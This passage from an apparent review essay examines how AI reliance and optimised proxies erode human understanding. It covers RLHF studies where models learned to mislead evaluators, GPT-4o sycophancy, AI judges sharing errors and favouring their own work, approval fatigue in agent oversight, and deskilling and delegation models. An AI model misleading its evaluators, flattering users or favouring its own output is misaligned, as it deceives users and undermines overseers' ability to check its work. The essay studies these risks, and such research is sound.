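|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators spent as much time as before on the stories and slightly more on the programs, so they hadn't become lazier. Wrong programs had become harder to read, so the students relied more on simple tests of their own, which the programs often passed. This looks like the start of the loop on a small scale, with people who understand less falling back on a proxy that the training has already made less informative.

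However, much of the result may come from mistakes in the experiment. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the language model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

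Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it still didn't gain reward while losing accuracy. So the missing text explains the failure to learn, but something else in the old setup must have contributed to reward rising as accuracy fell. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Wen told them that the reward model lacked the full story because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either, though those judges had other aids.

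Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. The dispute is still informative, because a reward model that has never seen the story is an extreme case of an evaluator without understanding. The model could earn reward by being right only once both it and the reward model could read the story. How much harm the pressure does may depend on how much the evaluator can see, which would make declining understanding more dangerous.

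Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in products whose developers optimized for users' reactions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a well-known case from April 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became so sycophantic after an update that it told a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was incredibly powerful. The training had amplified users' preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a two-stage theory of how this happens. If raters favour answers that agree with them, the reward model learns that agreement is good. Training against that reward model can then make the language model agree more, even with false statements.

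### AI judges with the same blind spots

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters, often several at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This works only if the models make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three models from different companies as judges (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on 400 pairs of responses whose better response was already known. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

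With that correlation and an error rate of 8%, two judges are wrong together on almost 5% of the pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. When one is wrong, the other is wrong too about 60% of the time. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. The three judges provide as much information as 1.4 independent ones. A panel of ten, made from five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of only 0.21 but was still worth just 3.5 independent judges.

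The more accurate judges shared more of their errors. This resembles the review example, where most of the flaws left at the end are subtle. But Hossain and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Adjusting for how hard the smaller models found each pair made almost no difference, and when they trained small judges on preferences, the correlation fell slightly. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. Randomly changing up to 10% of the key hardly affected the correlation among the smaller judges, but judges that are right 92% of the time make so few errors that a few wrong labels would matter much more.

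Other studies have found similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on tasks where 100 people had labelled each item, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized decision model, though disagreement among the human raters could be part of the reason. Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak judges, whose errors had a correlation of only about 0.07, made the panel's errors more independent. But on the same 400 pairs, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three strong judges.

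Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Judges also underrate models more accurate than themselves, so they are least useful for assessing systems that outperform them. People would need correct answers from another source to detect either bias.

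Some judges may also favour their own work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites earlier research that raised this concern, and its results suggest that the preference may extend to related models. If a developer let such a judge choose between the judge's own work and something better, the judge could pick the worse work and rate it favourably.

### When a benchmark redefines the ability

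In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of benchmark scores. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmarks can overstate what models can do at work. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Of these two, only training for the test is an example of Goodhart's law, because a benchmark limited to easily graded tasks would miss things even if nobody optimized for it.

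Epoch could see the gap because its staff had their own idea of good work. Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that a field can lose such an independent idea. Goodhart's law assumes that the proxy drifts away from a stable target, but in the loop Kalaitzidis describes, the target changes too. Researchers treat success on a benchmark as evidence of an ability, build systems that succeed on it, and gradually come to define the ability as whatever those systems do. They then see no gap, because they no longer have a separate idea of the ability to compare with the score.

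His main example is a proposal for AI that learns autonomously by continually adapting to its surroundings. The proposal's creators criticize current models for learning almost nothing after release. But Kalaitzidis argues that their evaluation, which includes how quickly a system learns a task, could not distinguish a system that truly adapts from one that gets the same score some other way. He suggests working out in advance what an ability requires and checking whether a system without that ability could still pass. He says researchers should reject this method if the resulting tests predict behaviour in new situations no better than ordinary benchmarks do. He doesn't run that comparison, and auditing a single proposal can't show that a whole field has redefined its goals.

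The history of AI offers some evidence against Kalaitzidis. When machines have passed tests of intelligence, sceptics have repeatedly said that the tests did not capture what they meant by it. Neth defends this habit, which others call moving the goalposts, as a reasonable way to update an imperfect proxy. These sceptics still have an idea of intelligence separate from the test. They would fall into the trap Kalaitzidis describes only if they stopped objecting because they had come to equate intelligence with the score.

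## How relying on measures and machines weakens understanding

A misleading score does limited damage as long as people can still tell good work from bad without it. A feedback loop forms if people gradually lose this ability by relying on scores and machines. They may lose skills they no longer practise, or stop paying attention to results that nearly always turn out fine. They may start to treat the measure as if it were the thing they wanted, which researchers call surrogation. If machines do the work that beginners used to learn on, fewer beginners may become experts.

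### Out of practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explains why the operators of automated plants are poorly prepared to take over when a machine fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring an automated process may be inexperienced again. Yet taking over usually requires more skill than ordinary running, because something has gone wrong.

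Most recent experiments have instead tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and a random half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

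The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. (The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which matter most for catching a machine's mistakes, probably because programmers without AI typically ran into three errors and had to work out their causes, while those with AI typically ran into one.

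These programmers failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had. They took the quiz within about an hour, and no job required them to remember Trio. The pilot studies also showed how hard it is to keep people from using AI. In the first, 35% of the group told not to use AI used it anyway, and in the next, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and checked screen recordings.

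Students show a similar pattern. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) analysed 55 computer science students who solved three beginners' problems with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code, against 69% for the search group, but remembered less about the tasks, scoring 41% against 53% straight afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. The gap barely changed over the two days, which suggests that the ChatGPT group had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment with beginners in Python, in which AI help raised coding scores without significantly affecting what people retained, even a week later.

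Agents that edit the code directly leave people even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used such an agent. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

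Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better because they started from better code, but they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that code. So these students understood their code less well, but this hadn't yet visibly hurt their results, and they still preferred the agent. A software team in the same position would see little reason to worry.

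The largest of these studies suggests that willingness to make an effort matters as well as knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the two on fractions, some participants had a sidebar with an AI model that had been given the answers, and lost it without warning before the last three problems. In the first of these, they solved 57% of those problems, against 74% for people who had never had the AI. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second, the researchers screened everyone before providing the AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group skipped more problems in both experiments, though the difference in the second was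 not statistically significant.

Since people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, it is more likely that the control group had warmed up by doing the earlier problems by hand and that some of the others lost interest when the answers stopped coming. Participants also got no extra pay for correct answers. Sessions this short can't show whether such effects build up over months of use, which is what matters for the feedback loop.

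Liu and colleagues build on a longer experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than students with only their books and notes, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A third group used a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as the students who had never had AI. Hints therefore appear to avoid the harm, but the large improvement in practice still didn't lead to more learning.

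In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) propose a cycle in which relying on AI reduces students' effort and confidence, and lower confidence makes them rely on it more. They found worry about reduced thinking in 39 of 49 essays by Swiss students. The essays are evidence only of what students believe, and Favero and colleagues themselves say the evidence that lower confidence increases reliance is weak.

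### Experienced doctors without their AI

None of these participants lost a skill they had used for years. The best-known evidence for that kind of loss comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. Once introduced, the tool was on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

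The 19 doctors had been practising for 28 years on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the tool, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed. The later patients were somewhat younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the doctors' workload or the season could have contributed, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, stayed at about six per 100 examinations, so if the doctors missed more growths, they missed less urgent ones. The detection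 rate is itself a proxy for preventing cancer, although earlier research links higher rates to fewer cancers.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors' skills may have shifted. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors get less practice at spotting them and may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmful only where hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs proper trials.

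A prospective study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
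| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly before and after AI. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

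The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that the effect may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian study also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, which may account for some of the Polish decline. Its figures for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp, a range that overlaps with the Polish estimate of an 11% to 47% fall.

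Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady, although they might otherwise have improved. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. So the popular claim that AI makes experienced doctors worse depends on one before-and-after comparison.

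### Watching without looking

The Polish doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people using an AI detection tool moved their eyes less while inspecting the bowel. They infer that doctors start to wait for the tool's markers instead of searching systematically. A doctor with this habit could do badly on a day without AI and recover within weeks of giving up the tool, which would fit both the Polish and the Norwegian results.

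Lost attention is easier to reverse than lost skill, but it can do as much damage when something goes wrong. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people began missing things after about half an hour of watching a display where almost nothing happened. Because the machine rarely fails, a plant operator has to watch such a display for a whole shift.

AI agents cause a related problem by asking for approval too often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how people oversee automated systems. A person supervising an agent has to follow its plan, tool use and output, often faster than anyone can read, while approving one request after another. Many people develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. The paper concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer", since the job wears down the attention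 and judgment it requires.

They also describe how this could affect what the agents learn. A tired supervisor approves plans that sound fluent. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, agents will learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and supervisors will then scrutinize even less. Unlike in the earlier examples of training on approval, where reviewers kept their skill, the reviewers here get worse as the flaws become harder to find.

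This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from developers' own accounts or from other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. That makes adapting harder, but surely not impossible. People could learn which few approvals matter, though they would need to understand the system fairly well to do so.

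### When the measure becomes the goal

Managers might keep their skills but stop using them. Suppose a hotel chain wants guests to feel looked after and tracks this with a survey. A manager who games the survey by begging guests for top marks knows that the marks are not the goal. A manager who surrogates, by contrast, has stopped noticing that the marks and the goal differ, and sincerely believes that raising the survey score is the strategy.

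Choi, Hecht and Tayler studied this in experiments in which participants played managers carrying out a company's strategy. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), participants were more likely to treat a measure as the strategy when their pay depended on that one measure. The effect was weaker when pay depended on several measures of the same goal, presumably because it is harder to mistake several numbers for one thing. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), participants who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to treat a measure as the strategy.

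Choi and colleagues explain surrogation as a form of what psychologists call attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. Asked whether the guests are happy, for example, they answer with the survey score. This explanation suggests that surrogation should get worse as understanding declines, because the original question becomes even harder to answer. Surrogation and declining understanding would then directly reinforce each other, but the experiments didn't test this, since they varied pay and involvement rather than how well people understood the business.

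In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change. People often begin with rich, subtle values and then enter a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them. Someone takes up exercise for their health, buys a step counter, and ends up caring about the number of steps. Unlike surrogation, where people mistake the measure for their goal, value capture changes the goal itself, so correcting that mistake may not help. A captured person might agree that steps are not the same as health and still chase steps.

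Nguyen argues from examples rather than experiments. Some of what Nguyen describes is harmless or even useful, since many people would not exercise at all without the counter. The concern for the feedback loop is that people who no longer care about what a measure leaves out have no reason to look for it, even though they could still notice a problem if they did. Kalaitzidis describes something close to value capture across a whole profession, in which a field gradually redefines an ability as whatever scores well on benchmarks.

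Something similar may be happening in software. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (automated checks of small pieces of a program). This could be surrogation, or a sensible shortcut by busy people who know that tests miss things. To tell the two apart, researchers could show the developers a program that passes its tests but clearly does the wrong thing, and measure how long they take to object.

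*Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) raises the same concern about safety cases, the documents in which engineers argue that a system such as a nuclear plant is safe enough to operate. Safety cases are meant to show that somebody understands the risks. Engineers can now generate them faster with AI, and Bloomfield worries that organizations will end up optimizing for producing documents. Reviewers may not notice, because people tend to think they understand a complicated system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield has no experiment showing that this is happening, but safety cases would be a particularly bad proxy to lose because they are supposed to measure understanding itself.

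### Where the next experts come from

Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of 1983 depended on operators who had learned their trade running older plants by hand. Later generations of operators would not have that experience. Catalini and colleagues have much the same worry about automating entry-level jobs.

The supply of experts could shrink because companies hire fewer beginners or because the beginners they hire learn less. The experiments above provide evidence only about the second possibility. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the AI group scored lower at every level of experience, but only four participants had three years' experience or less, so the study is weak evidence about real beginners. Bergh and Vassar's first-year students are more like those beginners, but they took part for only a few hours, which is much shorter than an apprenticeship.

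Output may also stop revealing who has learned. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with more background knowledge produced better web pages when they worked with the chatbot. With the agent, nearly everyone did well, and background knowledge no longer predicted the result, though it still strongly predicted who understood the code. A manager who judged these students by their web pages couldn't tell which of them could one day supervise an agent. A company that relies on output as a proxy for skill might therefore stop training people without noticing.

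Some evidence from medicine points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later scored better on quality measures than doctors who learned without it. The study used past records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors gained most while using the tool and showed no loss afterwards. In both studies, the tool pointed at something on a screen while the doctor still did the examination, which is quite unlike an agent doing a junior engineer's whole job.

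### Why Go players got better

The clearest case of people improving alongside a superior machine is the board game Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a strong Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Players' moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared in 2016, and more of them were moves nobody had tried before.

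Some of this improvement may be memorization. The program that judged the moves would rate players highly if they had memorized openings that similar programs often play, whether or not they understood why those openings work. Even so, these data are not evidence that powerful AI has ruined professional Go.

Professional Go players study with Go programs but have to play without them, against opponents who punish their mistakes. Each game therefore gives them practice at finding moves on their own and shows them what they have failed to understand. Go also has an unusually good measure of success. The goal is to win, and the rules determine who has won, so the measure matches the goal. A software team doesn't have this regular unaided practice or such a reliable measure unless it deliberately creates them.

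The way people used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study points to a similar explanation. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they worked:

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
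| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had the AI check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, as good as the group without AI. The other 12 AI users averaged about 33%, so the whole loss came from half of the AI users. People who asked the AI only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who had it do everything.

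People chose how to use the AI, and better programmers may prefer to ask about concepts, so we can't conclude that anyone can avoid the loss by asking better questions. Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how much such differences between people can matter. Participants who used the AI for direct answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, and those who used it for hints solved 76%. But participants who had access to the AI and ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. An unused sidebar can hardly have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start, although the short pretest had found no significant difference. Bastani and colleagues' result is better evidence, because the researchers decided which students got hints and which got answers.

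### Doing a task and judging it

Nearly all of this evidence is about relying on a machine to do a task. The loop also depends on people losing understanding because they rely on a measure to judge a task. For example, an engineer might write every line of code by hand but rely on tests to judge whether it works. The studies of AI help don't show that this engineer's judgment gets worse.

There is fairly strong evidence that people learn less about how to do a task in the short run when AI gives them the answer, but only weak evidence that experts lose skills they already have. The evidence that people get worse at judging results is weaker still. Choi, Hecht and Tayler's experiments show that people can treat a measure as the goal, but not that these people then become unable to judge results without it. The closest evidence on that point may be in the last row of the table, where the programmers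 who kept asking the AI to check and fix their code scored lowest, below even those who had it write everything. But there were only four of them, and they may have asked for so many checks because they were already confused.

Some automated evaluation may improve understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers without AI seem to have learned from errors that the computer reported when they ran their code. After an error message, a programmer still has to find out what went wrong, while a passing test leaves them nothing to investigate. If this is right, a team could learn a great deal from a test suite while its code often fails, but very little from the same suite once agents have become good at passing it.

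An experiment could test directly whether relying on measures weakens understanding by keeping the work the same and varying only how it is judged. Two groups of programmers could write the same programs by hand for several months. One group would have automated tests, while the other would have to read and run the code to decide whether it was right. Both groups would then look for planted faults in unfamiliar programs without any tests. If the group that had relied on tests found just as many faults, reliance on measures would not by itself weaken understanding, and the loop would operate only where people had also handed over the work to machines.

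## When the links add up to a runaway loop

The loop could be harmless even if every link in it is real. The outcome depends on the loop gain, g, which is the further loss that one unit of lost understanding causes after one trip round the loop. The decline gradually stops if g is less than 1, but otherwise it continues until people have little understanding left to lose.

An initial loss of 1 leads to further losses of g, then g², then g³, and so on. When g is below 1, the losses add up to

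total loss = initial loss / (1 − g)

| Loop gain | Total loss from an initial loss of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | Runs away |

We calculate the gain by multiplying the strengths of the links. Suppose a team judges another 0.8% of its changes by tests alone for every point of understanding it loses, and loses half a point of understanding for every extra 1% it judges that way. The gain is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and an initial loss of 10 points grows to about 17. Halving the strength of either link would halve the gain. One weak link can therefore keep the loop from running away, which matters because there is very little evidence that relying on measures makes people worse at judging results.

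A loop with a high gain can still do damage slowly. A loop with a gain of 1.1 that takes five years to go round turns a loss of 1 into 3.3 within a decade. A loop with a gain of 0.9 that goes round every month turns the same loss into almost 10 in that time, then levels off.

The gain can also vary with circumstances. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model of delegation and checking, a small loss of checking ability changes a worker's behaviour a lot near one threshold and very little further away. If the gain is below 1 in some conditions and above 1 in others, whether a team ends up with lasting skill or lasting dependence may depend on where it starts. The boundary between the starting conditions that lead to each outcome is a tipping point.

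### Two outcomes for the same person

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who does many similar tasks over a long period and hands some of them to an AI. Write θ for the person's skill, A for the AI's skill (both from 0 to 1) and p for the share of tasks the person delegates. The error in a piece of work is the squared shortfall from perfect skill, so it is (1 − θ)² for the person and (1 − A)² for the AI. Skill and delegation then change as follows:

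rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − A)²]

In the equation for skill, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning. People learn from the tasks they keep, and faster when they have more left to learn. The term Δpθ represents decay, which grows with the share of tasks they delegate and the skill they have to lose. Δ is the strength of decay relative to learning. In the equation for delegation, people delegate more when the AI's errors are smaller than their own, and less when the AI's errors are larger. κ is how quickly they adjust. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

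If delegation never changes, skill in the model settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) from any starting level above zero. There is no loop in this case, because losing skill doesn't lead the person to delegate more.

Once delegation follows performance, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. Huang and Vishnoi's standard example has an AI skill of 0.5, a decay of 2 and an adaptation speed of 3. For a person who starts with a skill of 0.5, the results are:

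| Delegation at the start | Final skill if delegation stays fixed | Final skill if delegation follows performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

The balance point in this example is a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 1/3, where learning offsets decay and the person does as well as the AI, so nothing changes. With a delegation of 0.2 at the same skill, learning (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4) outweighs decay (2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2), so the person becomes better than the AI, delegates less, and gets more practice. With a delegation of 0.5, decay (0.5) outweighs learning (0.25), so the person falls behind the AI, delegates more, and practises less.

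So the same feedback that lowers one person's skill raises another's. Someone who starts at 0.2, delegating a fifth of their work, ends up more skilled than if they had kept delegating that much.

The tipping point rises with skill, along a curve that passes through the balance point. Beginners therefore tip into dependence at lower levels of delegation than experts, but even experts will tip if they delegate enough.

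### Why a better AI makes dependence more likely

In this model, people reduce their delegation only once they outperform the AI. A better AI outperforms people over a wider range of skill, so more of them keep delegating. Someone exactly as skilled as the AI has to delegate less than the following share of their work to avoid dependence:

| AI skill | Highest safe delegation for an equally skilled person |
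|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 5% |

Huang and Vishnoi prove that the whole curve moves this way. For any starting levels of skill and delegation short of the extremes, an AI can be skilled enough to tip the person into dependence without being perfect.

With a better AI, the problem can also take longer to show. A person who starts out less skilled than the AI may do better work with it at first, but they eventually do worse than they would have without it. This happens by the time their skill without AI would have overtaken the AI's. In the model, someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 and never uses AI would take about 0.7 units of time to match an AI with a skill of 0.5, but about 11 units to match one with a skill of 0.9. The advantage of using the stronger AI can therefore last up to 15 times as long.

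A person who has lost all their skill but delegates everything to an AI with a skill of 0.9 still produces better work than someone with a skill of 0.6, so this doesn't mean that people would be better off with a worse AI. Whether the reliance is bad depends on what happens when the AI fails and whether anyone needs to check it, and the equations include neither.

### Adding a misleading score

In the basic model, an external evaluator, such as a teacher or a benchmark, judges all the work and is always correct. The model therefore includes two links of the loop, from lost skill to more reliance and from reliance to lost skill, but leaves out how errors become hidden.

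In one extension of Huang and Vishnoi's model, people decide how much to delegate based on how skilled they believe the AI is, while the quality of the work still depends on its true skill. They show that overrating the AI makes dependence more likely. They don't say where the mistaken belief comes from, but it could come from a proxy that developers have optimized until it overstates the AI's skill. That connection to Goodhart's law and the example below are inferences from their equations, not results in their paper.

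A person with a skill of 0.6 who delegates 0.3 of their work to an AI with a true skill of 0.5 keeps their skill if they rate the AI correctly. Their skill slips to about 0.59 at first because they delegate slightly too much, but they notice that they do better work than the AI and delegate less, and their skill recovers.

Suppose an inflated benchmark score leads the person to rate the AI at 0.7. The balance point moves to a skill of 0.7 and a delegation of 0.18, which puts them on the wrong side of it. They think the AI is better than they are, so they delegate more and eventually lose their skill. Even a rating of 0.6 would have led to the same loss, since it puts the balance point at a skill of 0.6 and a delegation of 0.25.

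| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average error according to the inflated score | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| True average error | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The average error appears to fall by about a third when measured by the inflated score, but it actually rises by about a third, and the person who could have noticed this at the start is no longer able to.

This example keeps the inflation constant, but in the full loop people would overrate the AI more as they lost the ability to see its errors. Suppose they overrate it by half the gap between their own skill and perfect skill. A person with a skill of 0.6 then still rates the AI at 0.7, but someone with a skill of 0.9 rates it at only 0.55 and someone with no skill rates it as perfect. The balance point is now a skill of 0.67 and a delegation of 0.2. Compared with a constant rating of 0.7, this is slightly safer for skilled people, who overrate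 the AI less, and worse for unskilled people, who have even less reason to take work back.

### When people copy one another

People also decide whether to use AI by watching colleagues. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each person works either alone or with AI. A person working alone earns an amount proportional to their skill, with a maximum of 1 in the main example. A person working with AI earns a fixed benefit minus a penalty that grows as more people use AI, because AI-assisted work becomes more alike and so less valuable. People occasionally compare themselves with someone else and tend to copy whoever earns more. A person's skill rises towards 1 while they work alone and falls towards a minimum while they use AI.

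Suppose the minimum skill is zero and the penalty reaches 0.25 when everyone uses AI. In a population of experts, using AI is worth copying only if its benefit exceeds 1. Once everyone has relied on AI for a long time, someone who stops using it earns almost nothing at first, so AI remains attractive as long as its benefit is above 0.25. If the benefit is between 0.25 and 1, a population of experts and a population of AI users can each persist. This range narrows to 0.33–0.92 if people also occasionally switch at random.

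These figures assume everyone has the average skill, but the people working alone at any moment tend to be more skilled, since they have been practising. Their success gives others a reason to copy them, which weakens the loop. When Frigerio and colleagues tracked each person's skill separately, with skills adapting about as fast as people switched, they calculated that the range narrowed to between 0.79 and 0.96. Simulations gave roughly the same range.

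How much the loop weakens depends on how long people stick with their choice compared with how long they take to lose skill. In this example, the range disappears if people keep their choices for more than about four times as long as they take to lose half of an unpractised skill. But when people rarely switch, the population also splits into experts and dependents. Two populations could both have 40% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6, even if almost everyone is close to 0.6 in one and hardly anyone is in the other. An organization that tracked only average skill couldn't tell which kind of population it had.

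If AI output becomes more diverse, the penalty for similar work falls, and people keep using AI even when it benefits them less. When Frigerio and colleagues reduced the maximum penalty from 0.25 to 0.10, the benefit at which people abandoned AI fell from 0.79 to 0.65, while the benefit at which they took it up barely changed.

### Easier to start than to stop

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studies a similar population and separately works out the conditions for adopting AI and for going back. Without the penalty for similar work or random switching, experts adopt AI only if its users earn more than experts do, and the loss of skill matters only when people try to go back.

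Someone who stops using AI while everyone else continues has almost no skill at first and earns little, but improves for as long as they hold out. The population returns to independent work only if the loop gain for recovery also exceeds 1, meaning that each holdout persuades, on average, more than one other person to stop before going back to AI themselves.

In Lambiotte's main example, where expert work is again worth 1, the gain for recovery exceeds 1 only if the benefit of AI is below 0.32. If people relearn skills twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49. How quickly they lose skills doesn't affect either threshold, because experts still have all their skills and a holdout in a fully dependent population has none left to lose. It does affect how easily a mixed population tips into dependence. With a benefit of 0.6, the population tips when about 71% of people use AI if skills fade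 half as fast as people relearn them, and 48% if they fade twice as fast.

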